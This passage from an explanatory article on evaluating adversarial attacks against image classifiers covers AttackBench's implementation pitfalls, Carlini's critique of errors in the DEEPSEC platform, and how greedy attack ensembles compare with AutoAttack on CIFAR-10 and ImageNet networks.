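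Some programs crashed. The original Brendel & Bethge code stops if any image in a batch lacks a misclassified starting point, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN can stop with an error during its projection step. These errors are easy to notice, but a program with a bad default still returns adversarial examples, and its output doesn't show that much closer ones exist. On the project's website, Cinà and colleagues warn that such problems may have inflated published results.

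Several of the researchers who wrote AttackBench also have an interest in its rankings. Rony and Ben Ayed wrote AdvLib and helped develop DDN, while Cinà, Pintor and Biggio helped develop σ-zero, which had the highest L0 score. They may be better at running their own programs than the other programs tested. Using default settings reduces this risk, and the public code lets other researchers repeat the tests.

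### DEEPSEC: wrong code and unequal tests

In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, an attempt at a common testing platform. They compared 16 attacks and 13 defences using their own implementations. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, examined four of the attacks and one defence, and found at least one significant flaw in each.

On MNIST, DEEPSEC reported that the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 30.4% of images at an L∞ limit of 0.3. Carlini's version succeeded on 66% against the same network. DEEPSEC's version of JSMA succeeded in 76% of cases and CleverHans's in 95%, so DEEPSEC's version failed nearly five times as often.

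Carlini also ran DEEPSEC's fast gradient sign code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Chance therefore can't explain the gap between 30.4% and 66%, but it could explain many of the smaller differences in DEEPSEC's results. If two attacks both varied this much, their success rates from single runs would have to differ by about 19 points for us to be reasonably confident that one was better. DEEPSEC reported no measure of this variation. The method makes no random choices, so the wide spread suggests that something else in the program changed between runs.

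Some of DEEPSEC's comparisons would have been flawed even if its code had been correct. DEEPSEC created adversarial examples on an undefended network, then tested whether the ones that fooled that network also fooled the defended ones. The number of examples tested therefore varied from attack to attack.

DEEPSEC reversed the ranking of two attacks by calculating their success rates over different numbers of examples. Both attacks aim for the class the network considers least likely, LLC in a single step and ILLC in many. Against one adversarially trained network, DEEPSEC reported success rates of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC. But LLC's rate covered only 134 examples, while ILLC's covered all 1,000, so LLC fooled the network about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

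The team should also have suspected a problem when attacks on MNIST were less likely to succeed with an L∞ limit of 0.6 than with a limit of 0.2. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so an effective attack should do at least as well with it. A limit of 0.6 isn't meaningful anyway, because even a limit of 0.5 lets an attack turn every pixel of any image the same mid-grey, leaving nothing to classify.

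DEEPSEC's errors also affected its conclusions about defences. It found that a weak form of adversarial training worked better than PGD adversarial training, contrary to earlier results. Carlini points out that DEEPSEC's PGD training used too small a network, mixed in unaltered images, and stopped after 20 passes through the training data instead of 83.

Carlini checked only a few of DEEPSEC's methods, so his critique doesn't show that the rest were wrong. He advises comparing any new implementation of an attack with an existing one before using it. That would have exposed the JSMA error, because CleverHans already had a working implementation.

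### Why one attack isn't enough

The best attack depends on the network, even when the code is correct. The table gives L2 scores from AttackBench for three attacks that succeeded on every image.

| CIFAR-10 network | DDN, Foolbox | ALMA, AdvLib | APGD, AdvLib |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0 | 98.9 | 96.8 |
| Trained for provable robustness | 88.7 | 82.8 | 70.6 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 97.9 | 62.5 | 94.9 |
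| Misleading gradients | 83.2 | 37.6 | 95.8 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.6 | 98.4 | 95.7 |

Each of the three attacks scored highest on at least one network. ALMA was the best on two networks and by far the worst on two others. Someone who chose ALMA after testing it on the ordinary network would greatly overestimate the robustness of the network with misleading gradients.

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues addressed this by combining several attacks and keeping the closest adversarial example found for each image. They included the seven newer attacks described earlier, but not JSMA, DeepFool or CW. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries. They treated random restarts and targeted runs as separate runs, each with its own share of the queries.

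A greedy method built each ensemble by repeatedly adding the run that most improved the average score per extra query. Suppose 200 queries for one attack would raise the score by 0.4 points, and 1,000 queries for another would raise it by 1.5. The method adds the first, which gains 0.20 points per 100 queries instead of 0.15. It continues until the available queries run out or no run improves the score. This doesn't guarantee the best combination, but trying every combination would take far too long.

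These are the ensembles it chose with 4,000 queries. The totals include restarts.

| Distance | Queries for each attack |
|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 3,200, PDPGD 600, FMN 200 |
| L1 | APGD_min 2,900, PDPGD 800, FMN 300 |
| L2 | APGD_min 1,600, PDGD 1,400, ALMA 1,000 |
| L∞ | APGD_min 3,200, FMN 800 |

DDN received no queries, even in the larger ensembles, although it had the highest average L2 score in AttackBench. The best attack to run alone can still add little to a group if the others find equally close examples on the same images. ALMA can be more useful in a group despite its bad results on some networks, because the other attacks find closer examples on those networks.

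The method could have used nearly all its queries on one attack and its restarts, but it mixed at least two attacks for every distance. This is only indirect evidence that mixing helps, because Scionis and colleagues compare the ensembles with AutoAttack, not with a single attack given the same total number of queries.

### The ensembles against AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per network. Average scores on the original 17 networks and the 13 new ones differed by less than 0.4 points, so the chosen combinations also suited networks that were not used to build them.

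The table gives average scores on the 13 held-out networks. The last two columns count the networks on which the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack, first over the whole robustness curve and then at the standard distance limit.

| Distance | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Whole curve | Standard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
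| L2 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensembles have the clearest advantage in L2. At the standard limit, even the 4,000-query ensemble reduced accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack on all 13 networks. The ensemble also used fewer queries on seven of the eight CIFAR-10 networks, where AutoAttack used more than 5,800 per image.

In L∞, AutoAttack is still the better choice for measuring accuracy at the standard limit. It reduced accuracy further than the 12,000-query ensemble on eight of the 13 networks, so it must have found some adversarial examples that the ensemble missed. It also never averaged more than 6,691 queries per image. AutoAttack includes FAB and the gradient-free Square attack, neither of which was in Scionis and colleagues' pool.

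The whole-curve scores may slightly favour the ensembles. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten distance limits and drew straight lines between the results. Wherever the true curve falls steeply and then levels off, a straight line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. This could account for some of the difference of about 0.3 points in L∞, but is less likely to explain the 2.4-point difference in L2.

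AutoAttack's query count also varies much more than an ensemble's, because AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has fooled the network. In L2, it averaged 372 queries per image on the least robust held-out network and 7,006 on the one that required the most. Those figures cover only one distance limit, not the whole curve.

Tripling the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average score by 1.1 points in L1, 0.7 in L2 and 0.3 in L∞, so the smaller ensemble is enough for many comparisons. Extra queries can lower a network's robustness curve but never raise it. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, running the other 8,000 queries on the new defence is unnecessary.

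A high curve doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the attacks may have missed adversarial changes that exist. All the attacks in the pool rely on gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles can't reliably evaluate defences that hide or distort gradients. Testing such a defence requires adding attacks that don't use gradients.
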